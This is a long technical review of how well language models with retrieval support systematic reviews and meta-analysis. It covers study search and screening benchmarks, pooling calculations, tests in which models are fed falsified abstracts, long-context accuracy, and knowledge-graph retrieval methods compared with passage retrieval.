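| GPT-Researcher, GPT-5.4 | Right articles first | 48.8 | 88.4 |
| First 12 articles, no model | Ordinary ranking | 42.3 | 39.7 |
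| First 12 articles, no model | Right articles first | 74.4 | 79.6 |

Better search made almost no difference to one-pass RAG. Even when every article in the prompt was correct, GPT-5.4 listed fewer than half of them overall. Eight of the 86 reports in that test listed no articles, but the other 78 listed only about 53% of the articles on average. A rule that took the first 12 articles did much better than the model when the correct ones came first, though no real system would know the right order.

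Better retrieval raised the recall of GPT-Researcher, an agent that plans and runs its own searches, from 30.3% to 48.8%. Its searches together found 72.3% of the right articles with the ordinary ranking and 93.6% in the oracle test. Repeated searching was also inefficient because it kept returning the same articles. In a smaller test on 12 reviews, 13 searches returned 260 results but only about 48 different articles.

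The model may have left out the missing articles because it judged them ineligible, or it may have written a report with a dozen references because that is a usual length, although the prompt set no limit. The one-pass systems listed 10 to 13 articles on average, which fits the second explanation.

ProtoMA, a pipeline that Xie and colleagues built around explicit screening, gives evidence for the first. GPT-5.4 screened each candidate by its title and abstract, and every article it accepted appeared in the final list. The searches found 79.3% of the right articles, but screening accepted only 49.0% of those, so the final reports listed 39.3%. Human reviewers had the full texts, and ProtoMA wrote its own detailed criteria, so some rejections may reflect missing information or stricter rules rather than poor judgement. It is hard to say how many without a human screening the same abstracts.

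Finding more of the right studies did not reliably lead to the right conclusion. The researchers labelled each review's conclusion as positive, negative or mixed, and the systems' reports matched the label in 51% to 62% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reports matched in 59.3% of cases with BM25 and 51.2% with the specialised search, although the specialised search supplied more of the right articles. The difference is seven reviews, which could easily be chance.

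The researchers could match only about two thirds of the titles in the test reviews' lists to articles in the collection. Systems received no credit for listing an unmatched study, so the precision figures are probably too low. The recall figures cover only the matched articles, so recall on the full lists could be higher or lower.

### Lists of studies from an unaided model

MetaSyn shows that a system with retrieval finds about half of the right studies, but it does not test how many the same model could name without searching.

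The nearest evidence is old. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli et al. (2024) tested three chatbots from July 2023 on 11 systematic reviews of rotator cuff (shoulder tendon) injuries. They gave each chatbot a review's inclusion criteria and asked for the randomised trials that met them. They counted a reference as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

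| Model | Precision | Recall | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.4% | 11.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4 | 13.4% | 13.7% | 28.6% |
| Bard | 0% | 0% | 91.4% |

GPT-4 gave 119 references. Of these, 34 were invented, 16 were in the original reviews and 69 were real papers that the reviewers had not included. The model applied the eligibility criteria poorly. Only 49% of the 85 real papers were randomised studies, although the prompt asked for no other kind, and 22% were systematic reviews, which the prompt explicitly excluded. About 67% met the criteria for participants, 85% met those for the treatment, and all met the date limit.

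GPT-4 mostly got the subject right but often got the study design wrong, much as a similarity search would. Unlike a search, which returns only documents that exist, it also invented references that had plausible titles and named real journals. A real paper with the wrong design can damage a review as much as an invented one, and checking only that each reference exists would not catch it.

These numbers come from models more than three years old, tested on one topic with only 109 included papers. The researchers also tried two prompts for each review and kept the one that produced more references, which may have lowered precision. No one seems to have published the same test with models from 2025 or 2026. Current models can probably name more trials and invent fewer references, but o3's results on the hotel and World Cup questions suggest that the improvement would depend on how widely known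 the trials are.

The difference between GPT-4's 13.7% and the 48.4% for GPT-5.4 with retrieval on MetaSyn does not measure the benefit of retrieval, because the models, reviews and scoring all differ, and MetaSyn's collection was certain to contain the studies that counted. For a proper and inexpensive comparison, researchers could ask GPT-5.4 to name the studies for the same 86 reviews without any documents and match the titles to the same lists. However, the model may have read the published reviews in training, in which case it could repeat a reference list without applying the eligibility criteria.

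## Combining findings across studies

A reviewer who has found every eligible trial must still combine the results into one conclusion about how far exercise slows memory loss. A model can get this step wrong even when the search and selection have gone well.

### From separate results to one estimate

Reviewers first make the results comparable. Dementia trials use different tests of memory and thinking. A higher score is better on the Mini-Mental State Examination but means more impairment on the ADAS-Cog, a longer test common in drug trials, so reviewers have to reverse the sign of one test's results before combining them. The tests also use different units, so reviewers usually divide each difference between groups by the standard deviation of the scores. They must also choose a time point, since one trial may report results at both 12 weeks and a year.

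Each effect also needs a standard error. Many articles give a 95% confidence interval instead, and dividing its width by 3.92 recovers the standard error. An abstract that reports only a "significant improvement" provides neither, so its result can't be pooled.

Suppose three trials remain, and a negative effect means that the exercise group lost less memory.

| Trial | Effect | Standard error | Weight (1/SE²) | Share of total weight |
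|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 0.10 | 100 | 19% |
| B | −0.10 | 0.05 | 400 | 76% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 25 | 5% |

The common-effect model, which treats all three as estimates of one true effect, gives

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{100(-0.30) + 400(-0.10) + 25(0.05)}{100 + 400 + 25} = \frac{-68.75}{525} \approx -0.13$$

The standard error of this estimate is $1/\sqrt{525}$, or about 0.044, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to −0.05.

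Suppose the search misses trial B, the largest. The estimate becomes −28.75/125 = −0.23, with an interval from −0.41 to −0.05, so the apparent benefit grows by about three quarters. The answer still cites two real trials and the interval excludes zero, so a reader has little reason to suspect that anything is missing. If the search misses trial A instead, the estimate shrinks to −0.09 and the interval just reaches zero. Reviewers often repeat a meta-analysis, leaving out each study in turn, to see how much the result depends on any one of them, but they can only do this with studies they have found.

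Trial C's interval runs from −0.34 to 0.44, so although its result seems to contradict the others, it is compatible with a benefit as large as trial A's. The gap between A and B matters more. If all three trials measured the same effect, chance would produce this much disagreement about 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out a common effect but not often enough to be confident of one. A random-effects model, which lets the true effect differ between trials, gives −0.15 with an interval from −0.31 to 0.01 using the standard DerSimonian–Laird method. The benefit is therefore clear if the trials share one true effect but uncertain if the effect can differ between them, so a good answer states which assumption it makes and why.

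The choice between a random-effects and a common-effect model can matter a great deal. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a calculation from a Cochrane review of a cholera vaccine. One trial found 76% fewer cases after vaccination and another found 45% fewer. The reviewers used a random-effects model and reported a 64% reduction, with an interval from 19% to 84%. A common-effect model applied to the same data gives 68%, with an interval from 62% to 73%, which excludes the results of both trials.

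Language models produce digits the way they produce words, so some systems leave the arithmetic to ordinary software. In *AutoForest* (2026), a model extracts the numbers from full articles, the user can check them, and an R package calculates the combined estimate and the heterogeneity. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that goes from protocol to pooled result and demonstrates it on a single question, whether language models persuade people better than humans do. The pooled effect was 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. Even when the arithmetic is correct, the pooled result can be wrong if a trial is missing or a standard error was copied incorrectly.

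An unaided model, which is likely to know few of the individual trials, would seldom have the numbers to calculate a new estimate.

### The same conclusions with and without sources

*MedMeta* compares the conclusions that models write for the same meta-analyses with and without sources. Seven models wrote the main conclusion of each of 81 published meta-analyses, which span 24 medical specialties and draw on 2,250 primary studies. The models, all from around 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemma 27B, its medical version MedGemma, and three models built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

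In the simplest condition, the model received only the title of the meta-analysis. In a stepwise condition, still without sources, it split the title into sub-questions, answered them from training and wrote a draft. If a model acting as evaluator found the draft inadequate, it generated new sub-questions and revised the draft.

For noisy retrieval, the system searched a collection of 25,000 abstracts for each sub-question and gave the model the top five or ten. The collection held the 2,250 relevant abstracts and 22,750 that the researchers had picked at random from PubMed. In the oracle condition, the model received all the abstracts behind the meta-analysis, a median of 11. The researchers then repeated the oracle condition with abstracts that a language model had rewritten to report the opposite findings.

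Three LLM judges scored how closely each conclusion matched the published one, from 0 to 5. A 3 means the main findings are right but details are missing, and a 0 means the conclusion contradicts the original. The table shows mean scores with 95% confidence intervals, except for the title-only condition, for which the researchers did not give intervals.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Gemma 27B |
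|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Stepwise, no sources | 2.90 ± 0.21 | 2.70 ± 0.22 | 1.77 ± 0.22 |
| Noisy retrieval, 5 per search | 3.03 ± 0.16 | 2.90 ± 0.18 | 2.37 ± 0.22 |
| Noisy retrieval, 10 per search | 3.17 ± 0.18 | 2.94 ± 0.21 | 2.31 ± 0.22 |
| All the right abstracts | 3.16 ± 0.18 | 2.79 ± 0.20 | 2.58 ± 0.20 |
| Negated abstracts | 1.01 ± 0.19 | 1.19 ± 0.24 | 0.98 ± 0.19 |

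For the stronger models, stepwise prompting alone closed much of the gap between the title-only score and the score with all the right abstracts (75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 89% for o4-mini), but it closed only 17% of the gap for Gemma. In a comparison of retrieval with the title-only condition, gains from the extra steps would have appeared to come from the sources.

Some of the remaining differences are small relative to their uncertainty. With all the right abstracts, o4-mini scored 2.79, against 2.70 for stepwise reasoning without sources, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. Gemini's intervals overlap slightly, and Gemma's are far apart. A paired test could still detect a difference where the intervals overlap, because every condition used the same 81 reviews. The researchers ran paired tests only on Gemma and MedGemma, which gained 0.81 and 0.54 points, so their claim that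 retrieval was significantly better across models goes beyond what they tested.

MedGemma's medical training mattered mainly when the model had no sources. MedGemma beat Gemma by 0.40 points in the stepwise condition but by only 0.14 with all the right abstracts. This would be expected if the abstracts supplied most of the facts that the medical training had added.

The way the researchers chose the reviews favours retrieval. They kept a meta-analysis only if Gemini 2.5 Flash judged, on average over three runs, that a reader could infer its conclusion from the abstracts of its studies. This filter cut 1,463 candidates to 187, from which they sampled the final 81. The filter makes sense in a test of synthesis, since no model can reproduce a conclusion that depends on missing information. But ordinary reviews often depend on results that appear only in full articles, so abstracts would help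 less with them.

Another bias acts in the opposite direction. The reviews date from 2018 to 2025, so a model's training data may include some of their published conclusions, which the model could repeat without sources. The researchers sampled across publication years to limit this bias.

The noisy collection was also easy to search, because a reranker can readily separate exercise trials from random PubMed abstracts. Xie and colleagues' collection of plausible near misses is much harder to search. Gemini and o4-mini did as well with a search as with the exact sources, but that result may therefore not carry over to a real database.

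The scoring has weaknesses, but they probably do not explain the larger gaps. One of the three judges was o4-mini, which was also one of the models tested. Nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or biohealth, and about two years' experience, checked the judges on 20 of the reviews. Their scores correlated with the judges' at 0.65 to 0.81, with no systematic difference, though scores for a single conclusion could differ by more than a point. Their scores also rose when the models were given the right abstracts, by 1.03 points for Gemma and 0.74 for MedGemma.

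### When the evidence is false

When given negated abstracts, all seven models drew false conclusions from the false findings. They scored between 0.98 and 1.19, lower than they had from the title alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash could write a roughly correct conclusion for many of these reviews without sources, but it did not use that knowledge to question the abstracts.

The prompt told the models to base the conclusion strictly on the provided context and not to introduce outside knowledge. The instructions for negating the abstracts also asked for medically plausible findings. A careful human given the same task, with every source agreeing and no permission to look elsewhere, might well write the same false conclusion. Still, the result shows that a system told to rely only on the provided context, a common instruction, has no defence when its sources are wrong.

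Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, used false evidence that was much easier to spot. They took 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, each with the trials that the reviewers had used. They then replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated real medicine, an everyday object such as a SIM card, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. Nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, judged whether the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it or made no difference, with the option to answer "uncertain".

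Without the trials, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Once they had the trials, they mostly gave the answer that matched the altered evidence, whatever the treatment was. Telling them they were experienced clinicians and Cochrane reviewers made no difference. Telling them to be sceptical helped a little, but each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was still, on average, less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

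The models' written reasoning sometimes showed awareness of the problem. One response questioned the reliability of an article that included cocaine in a regimen of HIV drugs. Another reinterpreted the SIM card as a flat, possibly absorbable material. But a third calculated the difference between the "ladder" group and the control group without comment.

These were mostly small or older models, and the question format encouraged them to report what the studies found. Some tests reward that behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues planted statements that contradict common knowledge in long texts and counted an answer as correct only if it followed the text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash usually followed it. The other experiment counted the same behaviour as a failure.

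When trial findings conflict with established knowledge, a useful answer would report the findings and warn of the conflict. An instruction to use only the supplied context rules out that warning. Real collections contain retracted and fraudulent trials whose abstracts look like any others, so a system should at least check each study's retraction status before passing its abstract to the model.

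### Agreement with systematic reviews

Polzak and colleagues tested whether models reach Cochrane reviewers' conclusions when they read the same studies. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews, such as whether closing a hole in the heart with a device lowers the risk of stroke compared with medication. The model answers "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". It receives each study's full text where the licence allows, and otherwise the abstract. As in MedMeta, the researchers kept only questions that the supplied material could answer, requiring at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis to come from studies with usable numbers.

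The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, chose the reviewers' answer for 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so for 60.4%. There were 53 questions that no model answered correctly. No model reached 60% even on questions with a single source, so combining studies was only part of the difficulty.

Models did best when the reviewers had found a clear effect in one direction, and worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect". In one case, reviewers compared daily Covid tests for school contacts with ten days of isolation and called the effect on infections uncertain, because many test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 read the same article and answered "no difference". Unlike "uncertain effect", that answer suggests that a school can safely switch to testing.

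Part of the problem is the labels. The researchers labeled conclusions of "no significant difference" as "no difference", although a small trial can miss a large difference. In one case, two trials of drainage after surgery gave conflicting results, and DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had pooled the trials and found no significant difference, so the model's answer was marked wrong. The answer was defensible, but the model had not tried to combine the numbers.

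Accuracy also rose with the reviewers' certainty in the evidence and with agreement between the studies. DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every source pointed to the reviewers' answer, and 41% when none did. However, Polzak and colleagues measured agreement by having DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one source at a time, so the questions with no agreement are those it got wrong from every individual study. Part of the gap therefore reflects how hard the questions are for DeepSeek V3, not only how it handles conflict between studies.

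The researchers also tried a prompt that cast the model as a Cochrane author and asked it to summarise each study's design and population, grade the evidence, and then answer from the summaries. Accuracy was still linked to the quality of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3 lost nearly 20% of its accuracy. Because the model no longer had the original articles in the final step, some of the loss may come from numbers the summaries left out.

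Full text modestly helped the better models. DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 percentage points when given full articles instead of abstracts. Several of the weakest models did better with abstracts only, probably because they could not handle the longer text.

On MetaSyn, where the system also has to find the studies, a little over half of the reports matched the direction of the published conclusion. Xie and colleagues also measured the share of each review's key findings that appeared in the report, and the averages ranged from 27% to 36%. GPT-Researcher scored highest on key findings although it listed only 30% of the right studies, possibly because a model can reconstruct general findings from a few abstracts and its training.

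Neither benchmark includes an unaided model, so neither measures how much the sources add. Mo and colleagues ran the original MedEvidence questions with and without the trials, and the models agreed with the reviewers more when they had the trials. Together with MedMeta's results, this makes it fairly safe to say that sources improve the conclusions of models of this generation, but the improved conclusions are still well short of what a reviewer would accept.

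### Stating how strong the evidence is

Reviewers grade the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether 22 open-weight models could assign these grades to single clinical claims without the studies behind them. The grades the models stated were no better than chance.

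A simple classifier that used the models' internal activations did better, with a median AUROC of 71.8. AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 50. But the signal came largely from wording and did not transfer to other topics or grading systems, so it would be a poor basis for judging a new claim.

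The task was hard for reasons that have little to do with the models. A reader cannot tell from the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure whether two trials or twenty support it. Most of the grades came from an automatic ranking of single trials by risk of bias. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. Even so, a grade that a model states from memory deserves little trust. A system that has the studies can report the number of participants, the width of the interval and the degree of disagreement, all of which a reader can check.

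### Passages, whole documents or several searches

The three main ways to supply a model with many studies are to pass on the top-k passages from one search, put all the documents into the prompt, and run a separate search for each sub-question.

Top-k passages keep the prompt short but, as the news questions showed, rarely include every fact needed for an answer. They also separate a result from its source. Banerjee and colleagues tested this second problem on computer science papers, with questions that identified a paper by an author's name or a few words of its title. Both conditions drew on the same 11 papers, so the comparison is fairer than the one on news articles, where only the whole-document condition was certain to include the right sources.

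Given whole papers, five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 0.59 and 0.70 out of 1 on the answerable questions. Given only the top three passages, their best scores were between 0.51 and 0.57. They also declined to answer 24% to 40% of these questions with passages, against 13% to 18% with whole papers. Adding the paper's title and abstract to each passage improved the scores of four of the five models. A sentence such as "memory improved by 0.3" is useless for pooling if the model can't identify the trial it comes from. The size of the gap between whole papers and passages is uncertain because there were only 38 questions, each about one paper, and the models received only three passages.

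Reading everything at once avoids these problems, but accuracy falls as the input gets longer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on invented documents generated from a database, so that software could score every answer without a judge. Among the 26 models that ran at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the median loss of accuracy between the two lengths was 10.4 percentage points. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. DeepSeek V3.1, the most accurate at 128,000 tokens, fell from 95.5% to 90.5%.

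Accuracy fell most on questions that required counting, adding or comparing across documents. One large Qwen model answered 93% of them correctly with 32,000-token prompts and 61% with 200,000-token prompts. The longer prompts also contained more documents to combine, which made the questions harder, so the drop reflects both length and difficulty. Adding studies to a review likewise increases both.

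Newer models handle long inputs better than older ones, but their performance still declines with length. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the overall score by a relative 24.3% on average, but by only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The losses were largest in finding evidence and answering questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding evidence fell from 85.0 to 49.7, while its score for learning from examples in the prompt remained very high. *XL-DocBench* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on longer documents, although both accept a million tokens. A document that fits into the prompt can therefore still be too long for a model to read reliably.

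Whether these losses affect a review depends on whether the system supplies abstracts or full texts. In MetaSyn, 200 titles and abstracts take up about 87,500 tokens, or roughly 440 each. At that length, the abstracts of 38 included studies, the average per review, would need only about 17,000 tokens, well below the lengths at which the losses appear. If a full article runs to 10,000 tokens, the same 38 studies would need 380,000. Once the studies are chosen, a model can read all the abstracts together, but full texts need another method.

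Separate searches for each sub-question can bring in studies that one query would miss. MedMeta's noisy condition used five sub-questions and retrieved ten abstracts for each, so the model could receive up to 50. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did as well with these abstracts as with the exact sources, but weaker models did worse. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning scored 2.13 with ten abstracts per search and 2.55 with only the right abstracts. MedMeta has no single-search condition, so we can't tell how much the sub-questions contributed.

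Running several searches also retrieves more irrelevant studies, and the model then has to select from the results. On a subset of 12 MetaSyn reviews, increasing the number of articles retrieved in a single search from 5 to 200 raised the share of relevant studies found from 33% to 91%. The share that appeared in the final report rose only from 17.5% to 36.5%, and it was slightly lower at 200 articles than at 100.

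Another option is to divide the reading. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system in which a main agent splits a very long input among subagents and combines their answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system scored above 86% on questions that required aggregation at lengths up to about 524,000 tokens, and above 76% at lengths up to four million. It scored lower on questions with numerical answers, at 69%, partly because the scoring deducted points for each unit of error.

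A system could divide the work study by study, much as a review team does, and give each article to its own subagent to extract the effect, standard error, outcome and time point. Every prompt would stay short, and a reviewer could check the resulting table against the articles. The main risk would then be extraction errors. If the subagent reading trial B returned −0.01 instead of −0.10, the pooled estimate in the example would shrink from −0.13 to about −0.06, and its interval would include zero.

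## Questions that depend on links between entities

Extracting results study by study does not help when no single study contains the answer. For the earlier question about how exercise might affect dementia, one paper linked exercise to a blood protein and another linked that protein to memory loss. A similarity search scores each passage against the question separately, so it can easily miss the second paper, which never mentions exercise. A knowledge graph stores the protein once, with links to both papers, and software can follow those links from one paper to the other.

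### Building a graph from papers

Software first finds the entities in each document and gives each a type, such as drug, protein or disease. It then decides which mentions refer to the same thing. In *Dissecting GraphRAG*, Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026) link each medical term to an entry in MeSH, the controlled vocabulary for indexing PubMed. One model retrieves candidate entries, and another compares them with the text and picks the best match. Mentions with the same MeSH entry, such as "AD" and "Alzheimer's disease", become one node.

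Without such a vocabulary, software can compare the entities themselves. The pipeline used in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes an embedding from each entity's name, type and description. It merges a new mention into an existing node if the two are similar enough, and otherwise creates a new node.

Next, a model extracts the relations as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (exercise, raises, protein P). Many systems extract entities and relations in one pass, which can produce relations between entities missing from the entity list. *RAGU* (Komarov, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by extracting and checking the entities first, then accepting only relations between them. The software also groups repeated mentions of an entity and has a model write one description for the group.

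Finally, the software attaches each triple to the passage it came from, which matters especially when papers disagree. If one trial finds that exercise raises protein P and another finds no change, a graph with only a "raises" link hides the conflict. Lin and colleagues' pipeline keeps both candidate relations and gives each a confidence score based on how often it appears, how recent it is and how well the text supports it.

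### Searching the graph

Suppose that papers about the running question yield four triples, invented here for illustration:

- exercise, raises, protein P
- exercise, improves, sleep
- protein P, slows, memory loss
- dementia, causes, memory loss

The graph has five nodes, and software can search it in several ways. One is a structured query, which searches for one kind of link. In *Adaptive Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Question Answering* (2026), a language model turns the question into the name and type of one entity and the type of the other. "Exercise" plus "any protein" would return protein P and the documents that mention both. This method suits questions whose answer is a list, but it follows only one link.

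Hop expansion starts from the entities in the question and collects everything within one or two links. One hop from exercise reaches protein P and sleep, and a second hop reaches memory loss. In a real graph, the number of nodes grows quickly with each hop. A medical graph in a benchmark discussed below has about 13 links per node, so two hops could collect well over 100 nodes, most of them irrelevant.

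Path search looks for a route between two named entities. Here it finds a route from exercise to protein P to memory loss to dementia, and leaves out sleep. The last link runs backwards, because dementia causes memory loss. The path therefore connects exercise with a symptom of dementia and gives no evidence that exercise prevents the disease. Path search also finds nothing if any link on the route is missing.

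Personalised PageRank scores every node by how closely it is connected to the question. Imagine a walker who moves around the graph. At each step the walker follows a random link with probability α, or jumps back to one of the question's entities with probability 1 − α. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there. The software computes it by repeating this update until the scores settle:

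$$p_i^{(t+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,s_i + \alpha \sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{p_j^{(t)}}{\deg(j)}$$

$p_i^{(t)}$ is the score of node *i* after *t* steps, $s_i$ is its share of the starting points, $N(i)$ is the set of nodes linked to it, and $\deg(j)$ is the number of links that node *j* has. Exercise and dementia appear in the question, so each starts with 0.5. A common value of α is 0.85, which *RAGRouter-Bench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses.

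| Node | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 0.500 | 0.075 | 0.346 | 0.259 |
| Protein P | 0 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Memory loss | 0 | 0.425 | 0.154 | 0.241 |
| Dementia | 0.500 | 0.075 | 0.256 | 0.178 |
| Sleep | 0 | 0.213 | 0.032 | 0.110 |

In the first step, exercise splits its score between two links, so protein P and sleep each receive 0.85 × 0.5 / 2, or 0.213. After the scores settle, protein P has nearly twice the score of sleep, because it also receives some from memory loss. The method therefore favours entities that lie between the ones in the question, without anyone specifying a path. The system passes on the text attached to the highest-scoring nodes (the top 100 in *RAGRouter-Bench*).

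This basic version ignores the type and direction of links. If a paper reports that protein P has *no* effect on memory loss and the graph stores this as a link, the protein gets the same score as if the paper had reported an effect. The model has to distinguish the two cases from the text.

### Graph facts against no retrieval

In *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks*, Joy and Su (2025) compared the answers of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, when given only a question and when also given facts from a graph. Their system, BTE-RAG, uses BioThings Explorer, which combines 61 biomedical data sources into one graph. The software looks up the entities in a question and turns the links it finds into short statements such as "drug X inhibits gene Y", which are given to the models.

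The questions came from DrugMechDB, a database in which experts recorded, step by step, how drugs act on diseases. The first set asked which gene matters most in how a drug treats a disease, the second which biochemical substance the drug affects, and the third which drug treats a disease by acting on a given biological process. Joy and Su marked the gene answers by exact match. They counted the other answers as correct if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the reference.

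| Task | Model | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene (798 questions) | GPT-4o-mini | 51.0% | 75.8% |
| Gene | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| Substance (201 questions) | GPT-4o-mini | 28 close answers | 51 |
| Substance | GPT-4o | 30 close answers | 53 |
| Drug (842 questions) | GPT-4o | 129 close answers | 144 |

GPT-4o-mini gained far more than GPT-4o on the gene questions, and with the graph it scored higher than GPT-4o did alone. The graph corrected 245 of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers and 119 of GPT-4o's. Since the net gains were about 198 and 70 answers, the graph must also have made about 47 and 49 right answers wrong. These losses are about 12% and 9% of the answers each model got right alone, much less than the 51% that Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model lost with ordinary passages. If the rates of correction and loss stayed the same, the graph would help any model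 that answered fewer than about 85% of the gene questions correctly alone.

The gains on the other two tasks are weaker. About three quarters of the substance answers were still not close to the reference, and the table shows results from only one filter setting, which kept only the most relevant statements. Other settings gave at least 40 close answers, which is still a gain. On the drug questions, the two conditions performed nearly the same overall, and the small gain disappeared when Joy and Su removed more than 40% of the statements. The scoring may also miss some correct drug answers, because several drugs can treat a disease through the same process and the reference names only one.

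The test left out much of the difficulty of using a graph. Joy and Su had already matched the drugs and diseases in the questions to the right nodes. The links came from existing databases, so a language model did not have to extract them from papers. The system also looked up links separately instead of following a chain. For a gene question, it retrieved the genes linked to the drug and the genes linked to the disease, and left the model to find the gene that connected the drug to the disease.

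Lin and colleagues tested longer chains, using a graph that software had extracted from recent preprints, some of them in bioinformatics. They generated questions from paths in the graph. The preprints were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the answers from them. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B on the bioinformatics questions. Hard multi-step questions follow paths through entities with many links, so a search has many wrong links it could follow.

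| System | One link | Several links | Several links, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, step-by-step reasoning | 32.2 | 18.1 | 22.6 |
| Passages | 51.7 | 34.7 | 22.1 |
| Graph facts within one hop | 35.6 | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| Passages and one-hop graph facts | 61.4 | 35.2 | 37.7 |
| Think-on-Graph 2.0 | 60.1 | 39.0 | 51.9 |
| EvoReasoner | 75.2 | 56.9 | 56.1 |

Retrieved passages helped on the easier questions but not on the hard ones that require following a chain of links. One-hop graph facts alone were no better, because the facts near the starting entity rarely include the end of the chain. The large gains came from Think-on-Graph 2.0 and EvoReasoner, which explore the graph step by step and also read text.

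One-hop facts could also keep the model from using what it already knew. On counterfactual questions, which ask how a conclusion would change if one detail were different, the model scored 83% without retrieval and 0% with only one-hop facts. With those facts, it mostly replied that it did not know.

Lin and colleagues generated the questions from the same graph that the graph systems searched, so every multi-step question had a complete path in the graph, which a reviewer's question might not have. EvoReasoner also comes from the same earlier work as the software that built the graph. The 34-point gap between passages and EvoReasoner on hard questions is therefore a generous estimate of the benefit of searching a graph, although it is too large for these advantages to explain easily.

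The choice of graph method mattered as much as the choice between graphs and passages. HippoRAG 2, which uses personalised PageRank, scored 32.8% on the bioinformatics questions with Qwen2.5-72B, below the model's 36.3% without retrieval. With the larger DeepSeek V3.2, it scored 62.2%.

### Graphs against passages

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, built GraphRAG-Bench to find out which questions benefit from a graph. They used US cancer treatment guidelines and novels from before the 20th century. The questions have four levels of difficulty. The easiest require a single fact, the next require several linked facts, the third require a short summary of scattered information, and the hardest require something new, such as a scene retold as a newspaper article.

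The table shows answer accuracy for three of the systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. In the passage system, a second model reordered the search results before GPT-4o-mini read them. Microsoft's GraphRAG uses summaries of clusters of entities.

| Level | Collection | Passages | HippoRAG 2 | Microsoft GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Novels | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 |
| Single fact | Guidelines | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
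| Several linked facts | Novels | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 |
| Several linked facts | Guidelines | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Short summary | Novels | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| Short summary | Guidelines | 65.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 |
| Creative task | Novels | 38.3 | 48.3 | 39.1 |
| Creative task | Guidelines | 60.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that passage retrieval matches or beats graph retrieval on single facts and that graph retrieval does better on complex questions. On the novels, HippoRAG 2 leads passage retrieval by 10.5 points on questions that require linking facts, which fits this conclusion well. On the guidelines, which are much closer to the material of a systematic review, it leads by only 3.3 points on such questions and is also slightly ahead on single facts. Microsoft's GraphRAG did much worse than passage retrieval on the guidelines at every question level.

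GraphRAG-Bench doesn't test a model without retrieval, so its results show which kind of retrieval works better but not whether either kind beats an unaided model. GPT-4o-mini's training data may already cover much of what cancer guidelines recommend, and the benchmark can't separate the effect of that training from the benefit of retrieval.

The benchmark also measured how much of the needed evidence each system retrieved. On the linked-fact questions about novels, the original HippoRAG retrieved 87.9% of the evidence and passage retrieval 64.5%, but HippoRAG's answers scored lower, at 38.5 against 42.9. HippoRAG 2 retrieved only 69.8% but gave the best answers, probably because its material was much more relevant to the question. A search that follows links brings in many true, connected facts that don't help answer the question, and the model has to ignore them.

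Graph-based retrieval can also use many more tokens. On the guidelines, the average question took about 950 tokens with passage retrieval, 1,020 with HippoRAG 2, and 39,800 with Microsoft's GraphRAG in the mode that searches around particular entities.

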